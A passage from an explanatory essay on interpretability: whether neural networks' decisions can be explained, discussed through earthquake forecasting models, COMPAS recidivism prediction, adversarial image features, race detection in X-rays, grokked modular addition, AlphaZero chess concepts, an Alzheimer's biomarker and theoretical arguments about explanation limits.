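Stockman and colleagues suggested building the known laws into the networks. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, Fusion, that does so. One network summarizes the times and magnitudes of the last 20 earthquakes, taken in order. Separately, a fitted ETAS formula calculates how many earthquakes to expect since the latest one. Another network combines this number with the summary to estimate when the next earthquake of magnitude 3 or more will occur.

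Fusion had the best average timing score, by modest margins, on all five Californian catalogues and on the last part of an Italian sequence from 2016 and 2017. In the three parts of the Italian sequence, Fusion scored better than ETAS on the timing of 55% to 58% of the earthquakes. The Gutenberg–Richter law, which has one fitted parameter, did best on magnitudes in five of the six datasets.

The timing comparison was also uneven. Fusion could use earthquakes well below magnitude 3, in one catalogue as small as 0.6, while ETAS had only those of magnitude 3 and above. Xiong and colleagues limited ETAS in this way because shaking after a large earthquake hides many small ones from the instruments, and gaps in the record distort the fit of ETAS. Fusion's ability to use an incomplete record is a practical advantage. But on the Italian data its lead shrank as the researchers removed the small earthquakes,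 and ETAS often matched or beat it once the magnitude cut-off rose above about 2.3. The extra data therefore explains at least part of Fusion's gain. Fusion also ignores location, and nobody has yet tested it on earthquakes that happened after it was built.

*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) treats the forecast as an image instead of a list of events. Zhu's model, QuakeGen, is a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. During training, it learns to remove noise that the programmer has added to maps of real earthquakes. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by maps of recent activity, until a plausible map of aftershocks remains. Running the model a hundred times produces a hundred possible maps.

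Zhu tested QuakeGen on 80 main earthquakes from 2024 and 2025 against the Reasenberg–Jones model, the formula the US Geological Survey uses for its public aftershock forecasts. The network was clearly better at predicting where aftershocks would strike. For forecasts covering the first week, typical scores imply that it gave the places where aftershocks struck about twice the probability that the formula did. The aftershocks of the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula formed a band about 150 kilometres long, which QuakeGen reproduced, while the formula spread the risk over a broad circle. Zhu's forecast period begins at the main earthquake, so it includes the first 1.6 hours, whose aftershocks both models already had as inputs. That makes the task easier than it sounds, especially for a network that works with detailed maps.

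Reasenberg–Jones is a simpler model than ETAS, and QuakeGen's lead over ETAS was much smaller. In two parts of southern California, QuakeGen scored somewhat higher on both timing and location, though Zhu says only that it "matches" ETAS. Zhu's version of ETAS was at a disadvantage because it assumed the same background rate everywhere, while QuakeGen received a map of long-term activity. His ETAS also counted only the direct aftershocks of earthquakes already on record, not any that those aftershocks would trigger in turn. It therefore predicted too few earthquakes, typically 80% of the actual number in one-day forecasts and 63% in one-week forecasts. In a separate test on eight sequences, Zhu simulated the full cascade of aftershocks, and the two models came equally close to the real totals.

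The Noto forecast is the best evidence so far that a network can capture something the standard formulas miss. But the pattern it captured is easy to describe, and seismologists already knew it: aftershocks line up along the fault. According to Stockman and colleagues, ETAS usually spreads aftershocks in circles to keep the fitting simple. A formula that used a stretched shape instead would still be readable. Until someone tests one on the same 80 earthquakes, we can't tell how much of the network's lead depends on anything a person could not write down.

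### Two facts about a defendant

The best-known comparison in criminal justice involves COMPAS, the secret risk formula used in American courts. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions of who would reoffend with those of a simple linear formula. The simple formula did about equally well using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, while COMPAS uses 137 facts about each defendant. IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime* gives the accuracy of COMPAS as 65.2%, and GCN (2018), a news site on government technology, gives that of the two-fact formula as 67%, so each was wrong for about a third of defendants.

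COMPAS may not be a complex model, so this result alone cannot show what a complex learned model would achieve. But Dressel and Farid also tried more complicated methods, and Farid said in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that none of them improved on the two facts. He concluded that "there's no signal" left to find. Whether someone reoffends may depend mostly on things that happen after release, such as finding work or meeting old friends, and no model can extract those from a court file.

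The study drew more attention for another comparison, in which people recruited online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, read short descriptions of defendants and also got 67% right. But their task was easier than a judge's because someone had already picked out what matters. Each description listed only a handful of risk factors, such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences, much like the checklists that help professionals make better predictions. When other researchers varied the conditions, for example by giving people fuller descriptions, they found settings in which algorithms predicted better than people did. These later results weaken the claim that untrained people are as good as an algorithm, but they don't affect the finding that the two-fact formula matched COMPAS.

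### Rudin's argument and its limit

These cases fit Rudin's claim that, for structured data, interpretable models need not be less accurate. One of her reasons is that many datasets have a large number of quite different models that are almost equally accurate. The larger that group, the more likely it is to include a simple model, though finding it may take a long computer search and expert knowledge of the field. COMPAS, her own three rules and the two-fact formula all seem to belong to one such group.

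The argument implies that a readable equivalent is likely but not guaranteed, and two of the cases above are weak tests of it. If age and previous convictions hold nearly all the information in a court file that helps predict reoffending, every reasonable method will reach the same limit in accuracy. The same may be true of the aftershock maps, where Mignan and Broccardo saw accuracy level off at an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86. A simple model's success on such a problem is little evidence of how simple models would perform on problems where there is much more to find.

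Loan records, court files and earthquake catalogues are all structured data. Each row of an earthquake catalogue, for example, gives a time, a place and a magnitude. People do much of the work of prediction when they choose such columns. Late payments are a useful input because lenders know what a missed payment means. A short formula needs columns like these, so it can't be used where nobody has found them.

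QuakeGen is close to the boundary. Zhu converted a structured catalogue into images, and the clearest gain was in the shape of the pattern on the map. Weather forecasting lies further out. Zhu notes that diffusion models have produced more accurate forecasts than the best ones in operational use. Those older forecasts come from physical simulations, in which every equation has a meaning, although nobody could work through a simulation by hand.

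### Tasks without a short formula

Neural networks are far better than any short formula at finding earthquakes in raw seismograph recordings and marking when each wave arrives. This has to be done before anyone can fit ETAS. The classic method compares the average size of the ground's movement over the last few moments with the average over a longer period, and reports an event when the ratio crosses a threshold. A person can follow every step, but the method misses many small earthquakes, and a passing lorry can set it off. A second method searches for waveforms that closely match those of known earthquakes. It is about ten times as sensitive, but it misses earthquakes that have no such match.

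Neural networks trained on millions of labelled recordings now do the job about as reliably as a trained analyst, according to Zhu, and find many small earthquakes that the classic methods miss. Their catalogues contain up to ten times as many events. These catalogues can then serve as inputs to a readable formula such as ETAS, so a seismologist may understand every term of a forecast but not how the network produced the data behind it, which nobody can explain.

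Photographs pose a similar problem. A small movement of the camera changes almost every pixel, but the picture still shows the same cat, so no fixed set of weights on individual pixels will recognise it. For language, a person could read any entry in a table of how often each word follows the two before it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table would need 125 trillion entries, and it would still fail whenever the meaning depended on an earlier sentence.

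The strong claim, that people can never understand some decisions, can matter only for tasks where replacing the network with a simpler formula would sacrifice much of what the network can do. Interpreting photographs, text and seismograph recordings are such tasks. Lending is not, because a lender who owes applicants a reason can use a points table and lose little or no accuracy. If the lender uses a network anyway, applicants lack an explanation because of that choice, and the lender can fix this by switching to the table. With a seismograph recording, an analyst can often check the trace to confirm that the network marked the right moment, but that does not reveal how the network found it.

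## Features and methods that people do not use

Several experiments have found networks that label photographs or mark the arrival of earthquake waves using different signs than a person would, or using familiar information in an unfamiliar way. Researchers have worked out what some of these networks were doing, but still only partly understand others.

### Image patterns that mean nothing to people

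A programmer can make a network label a photograph of a dog as a cat by making tiny, carefully calculated changes to its pixels. The altered photograph, called an adversarial example, looks the same as before. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that these errors, which many researchers had regarded as malfunctions, occur because the network responds to real patterns that help predict the label in ordinary photographs but that people do not notice.

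They define a feature as any number that one can compute from an image. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and scale the feature f so that it averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if it remains useful after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set, here changes too small to see:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a measure of floppy ears has a usefulness of 0.8, and an invisible change to a photograph can lower this by at most 0.1. The measure is robust, because its usefulness stays at 0.7 or above. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.3, which an invisible change can lower by 0.5. Its usefulness is then −0.2, and it indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either feature, since both improve its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

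To show that networks learn from such fragile patterns, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of training photographs and altered each one invisibly until an existing network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then recorded that label as the correct one, so that a photograph that still looked like a dog was now labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set seemed mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

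| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row gives the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call the dogs in the test photographs cats and score close to zero. The new network could reach 43.7% only by learning the invisible patterns and relying on them more than on the visible ones. With random labels, a little information about visible features can get into the altered images and raise the score.

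The experiment shows that useful, invisible patterns exist, but it does not identify any of them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, we cannot expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". For example, explaining the label "cat" by pointing to the ears would make sense to people but leave out part of what the network used.

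Engineers can reduce a network's reliance on fragile patterns, though this sometimes lowers accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist invisible changes. Ordinary training on those images produced a network that was accurate and much harder to fool. The paper also gives little argument for treating brittle features as incomprehensible. A pattern that nobody can see might still have a short description. Physicists understand ultraviolet light, which people cannot see, because they can measure it and describe its effects.

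Later work has disputed how real the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for the second kind. Such a bug has no meaning to discover, so explaining the error would require describing the weights themselves.

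### Recorded race in X-rays

In medicine, a network may detect something that experts did not know was in the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98, where random guessing gives 0.5. Networks that distinguished Black from White patients had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

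The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. In the first four rows of the table below, a low score means the factor alone cannot account for the result. In the last two rows, a high score means the network did well without the factor.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 |
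| Differences in disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | Predict race from them alone | 0.64–0.65 |
| Visible signs of disease | Use only X-rays with no finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |

The checks were not conclusive. Some bone may have remained after the brightest parts were removed, and a network trained on a set with equal rates of disease reached only 0.75, which suggests that disease might contribute.

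The researchers also could not find the signal in any one place. Covering the regions that a standard explanation method marked as important lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole, so the signal must be largely repeated across the image. A machine setting that affects the whole image would have this effect, and so would a property of tissue found throughout the chest. Networks also did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

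Gichoya and colleagues assumed that radiologists cannot recognise a patient's race from X-rays. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* by showing 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. The radiologists identified race only slightly better than by guessing. A simple formula fitted to the internal activity of a network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, although the network had never been trained to recognise race. Ordinary expertise therefore does not include this skill, but the radiologists had no training for the task either, so the test does not show whether they could learn it.

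Since 2022, researchers have found parts of the answer, and many of them concern how and where images were made:

- *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links the predictions to the settings used to take the image. Gichoya and colleagues had found that the networks also worked on images from a single machine, but technicians can change settings from one patient to the next.
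- *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the groups.
- *An investigation into the causes of race bias* used MRI scans of the heart. Networks could still predict race after the researchers had removed the heart from the image, and did worse on images cropped tightly around it. The most active regions included fat under the skin and image artefacts.

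*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. When it compared X-rays that a network had confidently classified as White with those confidently classified as Asian, it found mostly differences unrelated to anatomy. The paper concludes that non-biological factors largely drive such predictions, but the method can't establish this, because the two sets may differ in ways that the network did not use.

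Researchers can sometimes limit a network's use of race without fully understanding how medical images reveal it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, found that cropping chest X-rays to a box around the lungs made diagnostic networks less likely to use race as a shortcut, without making their diagnoses less accurate. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that, for several kinds of medical image, even networks trained only to detect disease carry information about race in their internal activity. A network may not use this information in its diagnosis, but a doctor who sees only the diagnosis cannot tell whether it did.

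### Addition by rotation

A network may also use familiar information in an unfamiliar way. The best-understood example is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. To find the time five hours after nine o'clock on a 12-hour clock, a person adds 9 and 5 to get 14, then subtracts 12 to get 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add pairs of numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

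By studying the weights and the network's activity, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it found the answers. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is A = 270° and five hours is B = 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for A, and −0.866 and 0.5 for B. The identities give

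cos(A + B) = 0 · (−0.866) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = (−1) · (−0.866) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. Turning past the top of the clock has the same effect as subtracting 12, so the calculation needs no separate step for it.

The network must then turn the angle back into a number. For every possible answer c, with its own angle C, it computes a score:

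cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C

The score for two o'clock is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.866 · 0.866 = 1, the highest possible. Three o'clock scores 0.866, and eight o'clock, directly opposite two o'clock, scores −1. The network's answer is the number with the highest score.

On a clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours, so a small error could change the result. The network avoids this by using several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. In our 12-hour example, a second clock's hand could move 150° per hour. Two o'clock would still score 1 on this clock, but three o'clock would score −0.866. The two clocks' scores add up to 2 for two o'clock and 0 for three o'clock. The next-highest totals are 1, for twelve and four o'clock.

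The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five main clocks, whose hands make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns over the 113 hours. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network really worked this way. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with this sum reduced the error, suggesting that the formula was a cleaner version of what the network had been doing. Removing the five frequencies from the calculation reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. An explanation that merely matched the outputs would not have predicted these results, so there is good reason to call this one faithful.

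They could even follow how the method developed. The network first memorised the training pairs and then gradually built the rotation method alongside them. Finally, a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers. The sudden rise in accuracy came in this last phase, after the network had learned the method. This largely explains why the network learned these steps, but not why it settled on those five frequencies.

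*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same idea in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes earlier work in which networks without attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in its input) added using methods that do not rely on these identities.

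Few people would add 9 and 5 by multiplying cosines, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the calculation. People can therefore understand a method they would not use. But this task was unusually easy to analyse, because it had an exact definition, the researchers could test every possible input, and mathematicians had already developed the tools to describe the method. Recognising a cat has no exact definition, and nobody can test every photograph. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, points out that the trigonometric description is specific to modular addition.

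### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero had concepts that people lacked and whether people could learn them.

The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They found each one by searching for the simplest direction that fitted a plan AlphaZero had chosen, using both the network and the tree of possible moves it had examined. They kept only concepts that helped another AI agent choose moves. They also required that a concept be reconstructed better from activity in AlphaZero's own games than from activity in human games. This last test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

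Four grandmasters took part, all rated above 2600 and three of them above 2700. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. First, they solved the puzzles unaided. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's recommended moves and calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

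| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. One player accounted for nearly half of that improvement, and another got only one more puzzle right. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The players were given different puzzles before and after the lessons, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles' difficulty may have varied. The results are encouraging but do not establish how much the lessons helped.

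The players' comments suggest what they may have learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, usually a terrible trade. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the first bishop move "clever" and explained why it helped to provoke the pawn. Provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old idea, and Schut and colleagues suggest that the new element was the strategic queen sacrifice it prepared. On new puzzles for this concept, the same player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

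The study is evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman program's concepts. It gives little indication of how many of those concepts people could learn, because the researchers had filtered out the ones they could not teach to another AI agent. A player can also choose AlphaZero's move without understanding the direction in the network that represents the concept. The grandmasters could explain individual moves, but they did not produce a general rule that another player could use to tell when the concept applies.

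### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters to generalise from examples, so they did not have to describe the concepts in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words instead. They argue that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so describing a machine's concepts in existing words will distort them. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise.

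Scientists already coin terms for patterns that ordinary language has no word for. Criminologists, for example, use "near-repeat victimisation" to discuss a pattern in burglaries. They could coin the term because they already understood the pattern. A word for one of the features in photographs that people cannot see would be much less useful, since nobody could tell when to apply it.

Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal with two new words for language models, one that controls the length of a response and another that produces more varied responses. People use both words to tell a model what they want. Length and variety are ideas that people already have, so these experiments do not show that a new word can help people understand a concept that only the model has.

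### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Sometimes a network uses a feature that people already have a word for but have not thought to look for. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with seven billion parameters, on DNA sequences and the chemical marks attached to them. With another network added on top, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in the blood. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described an attempt to find out how.

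Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, and Goodfire's researchers expected it to be the main signal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Biologists had studied fragment lengths to detect cancer, but had not systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

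The researchers then fitted a simple formula, a logistic regression, to blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The formula used 11 measures of DNA fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates, and reached an AUC of 0.78 on a separate group of 25 people. Similar formulas based on methylation alone reached 0.55, and one that combined fragment lengths, methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from reached 0.84. The fragment-length formula did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, so it may detect something specific to Alzheimer's.

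If the finding holds up, researchers will have turned part of a seven-billion-parameter network into a formula whose inputs a biologist can measure and name. But with only 25 people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.56 to 0.95 for the AUC of 0.78, and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation alone), so the difference between the two is uncertain. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease, the same kind of problem that complicates the X-ray results. On its website, Goodfire describes the biomarkers as still undergoing experimental validation.

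### Do different networks learn the same features?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world. If human brains also build such a model, the concepts in future networks may be closer to ours than the examples above suggest.

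To test this, researchers compare the networks' representations, the lists of numbers into which they convert their inputs. The individual numbers need not match, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so researchers check whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar, for example by placing pictures of dogs close to pictures of wolves. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement tends to increase as models improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge with each other and with the human brain overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, as additional support.

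How similar models appear depends on how strictly researchers measure similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that vision and language models arrange inputs in broadly similar ways and place the same ones close together, but that the match was much weaker under stricter measures of distance.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a more serious problem, which is that a high similarity score between models is not by itself evidence that they share a model of reality. On a common similarity score, untrained models, which have learned nothing about the world, scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they agreed mainly in the early processing of their inputs, and agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. It likens this to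 vision in mammals, where many species detect edges in similar ways early on but differ greatly in how they use that information to plan and act.

Even when different networks use similar features, people may not use those features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other types of network on their altered photographs. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from the invisible patterns. The different networks had apparently converged on similar features that people cannot see.

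## Arguments that some decisions have no explanation a person could follow

Nobody has yet described the invisible image patterns from the previous section, and perhaps nobody ever will. Supporters of the strong claim, that people can never understand some decisions, base it on the limits of human memory, the mathematics of computation and the way networks learn. Critics reply that these reasons don't establish the claim, or that it matters less than it seems to.

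### Thousands of factors and a few items in mind

The simplest argument starts from the limits of human attention:

- A person can hold only a few separate items in mind at once. Psychologists' estimates mostly range from four to seven.
- A network's decision may depend on thousands of items.
- Therefore nobody can grasp such a decision.

The inventors of LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions, argued in 2016 that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, it is "not reasonable to expect any user to comprehend why the ..." (quoted in Demichelis, 2024, *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*). In their view, inspecting every weight would not help.

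The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Suppose a program answers "yes" when an odd number of 1,000 switches are on and "no" otherwise. The answer depends on every switch, and flipping any one reverses it, but anyone can follow the rule. People also get around the limits of memory by writing things down, dividing up the work and treating a group of items as one. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, has a proof of more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. None of them could hold the whole proof in mind, but specialists can check each part and see how the parts fit together.

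The number of factors therefore matters less than whether they fall into groups that a person can name. A thousand entries on a bank statement may come down to "spent more than they earned in nine months out of twelve". Mathematicians divide a proof into smaller, meaningful results, but training does not divide a network in this way. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees this as a difference between networks and other complicated things that scientists study. Biologists can often tell whether a question is about molecules or cells, but it is frequently unclear whether a network's behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or some mixture of these. Nguyen warns that "no succinct or human-comprehensible description may exist" of what networks compute, though counting the factors cannot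 show whether one does.

### A shorter description must go wrong somewhere

Some functions provably have no short description. For example, a lender's rule that uses three yes/no facts must cover 2³ = 8 combinations, so eight ones and zeros can specify any such rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 strings of ones and zeros have five digits or fewer, counting the empty string. So in any given language, at most 63 of the 256 rules can have a description that short.

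With 20 yes/no facts, the column has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 digits, or bits, and the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. The number of descriptions with at most k bits is 2^(k+1) − 1. To save more than 100 bits, a description can have at most 1,048,475, so the share of rules with such a description is

share < 2^1,048,476 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^(−100)

This is less than one in 10³⁰. For almost every rule, no description is much shorter than the full table.

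Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this kind of mathematics to AI. He measures the complexity of a function f by K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. His "Complexity Gap Theorem" concerns a model f and a simpler function g that serves as its explanation. For some constant c,

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

The proof is short. If g agreed with f on every input, the two would be the same function. The short program for g would then also compute f, so f could not need a longer one. The theorem supports the following argument:

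- An explanation of a model is a simpler function that stands in for it.
- A sufficiently simpler function differs from the model on some input.
- People can understand only simple functions, and some models are not simple.
- Therefore every explanation of such a model that people can understand is wrong somewhere.

The theorem holds, but this conclusion is much weaker than the strong claim. One wrong row in a table of a million is enough to satisfy it, and that row may be a combination of facts that no borrower has. Rao himself argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for one region of inputs. Our loan applicant wants an explanation of one refusal, which doesn't require a replacement for the whole network.

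We can also infer little about real networks from the counting argument, because almost all of the functions it covers are patternless tables. Nobody could learn such a table from examples, since the rows in the training data would not help predict the others. A network that does well on new borrowers must be using some regularity. The network that added by rotation, for example, could learn from 30% of its table only because one short rule produces every row.

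A large number of parameters also doesn't prove that a function is complex. The parameters are one way of writing the function down, and a much shorter way may exist, as with the aftershock network whose 13,451 parameters did little more than a one-line formula. The training program, the data and the random seed (the number from which the computer generates the starting weights) together also describe the network, because in principle anyone who has them can rebuild it exactly. If the dataset is small, they may take up less space than the weights.

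Rao also estimates how long an explanation may have to be when the output changes only gradually with the inputs. One can then divide each input's range into steps and list one output for every cell of the resulting grid. With ten steps per input, two inputs give 100 cells and 20 inputs give 10²⁰. In general, the grid needs a number of bits on the order of

(L/δ)^d · log(L/δ)

where d is the number of inputs, L is the steepest slope and δ is the largest permitted error. This helps explain why photographs, with thousands of inputs, are harder than loan records. But the grid is only an upper limit. The average of 20 numbers also changes gradually, and a person can describe it in five words.

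Length is a poor measure of how understandable a model is. Rao treats every function below a certain complexity as interpretable, but someone who reads even a short training program and its seed still has no idea why the lender refused the applicant.

### Computations without shortcuts

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has long studied short programs with complicated behaviour. His best-known example, rule 30, acts on a row of ones and zeros. To find a cell's next value, look at the cell, its left neighbour and its right neighbour:

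new value = left XOR (cell OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two values is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Starting from a single 1, the first steps are:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |

The middle column of rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and then looks random. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with substantially less work than running it step by step. He suspects that rule 30 is such a process, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing its middle column.

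Wolfram has applied the idea to machine learning. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) summarises his argument as a trade-off: if engineers required machine learning to be understandable, it could not draw on the power of irreducible processes. Concluding that some decisions have no explanation a person could follow requires two more premises, that capable networks use such processes and that people understand a process only if they have a shortcut through it.

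The premise that an explanation requires a shortcut is doubtful. Anyone can explain why a cell in the cellular automaton rule 30 is 1 by pointing to the three cells above it, and can explain each of those in the same way. People lack a way to skip to a later row without computing the rows in between. But an applicant who wants a network's decision explained does not need to predict its output faster than the network can compute it.

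The premise about networks is uncertain too. The lender's network finishes after three rounds of calculation, so a shortcut could skip very few steps. Irreducibility is more plausible for a language model, which produces text piece by piece and uses each piece to choose the next, so a long answer takes thousands of passes through the network. Even then, some features of the result may be predictable. Wolfram says that irreducible processes contain "pockets of reducibility". For example, physicists cannot follow every molecule in a gas, but they can calculate its pressure.

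Rule 30 shows that an explanation can exist and still be too long to read. The value in the middle of the millionth row depends on about a trillion earlier cells. Each step back through those cells is easy to follow, but there are too many steps for a person to follow them all.

### Readable rules and expert systems

Cheng's own argument is about expert systems, programs made of if–then rules that engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists. They were the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. In condensed form, the argument runs:

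1. Suppose people could fully explain a large language model.
2. Then some set of readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input.
3. A set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than large language models.
5. Therefore no set of readable rules can cover everything the model does, and its valuable abilities are precisely the ones that such rules cannot capture.

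Cheng supports step 4 with forty years of history, but that history concerns rules that people wrote by hand. Step 3 extends the term "expert system" to any readable rules, including rules that researchers might one day extract from a trained network. The failure of handwritten rules is not evidence about extracted ones.

The argument also leads to a false conclusion if taken literally. The lender's 3,151 parameters already give a set of rules that describes the network on every input, with instructions such as "multiply card use by 0.31 and add the result to the total". A person can read each instruction, and together they are exactly as capable as the network. Cheng must therefore mean something stricter by "readable", perhaps a manageable number of rules with familiar meanings. He would then have to show that no such rules could match a language model, which is the point in dispute.

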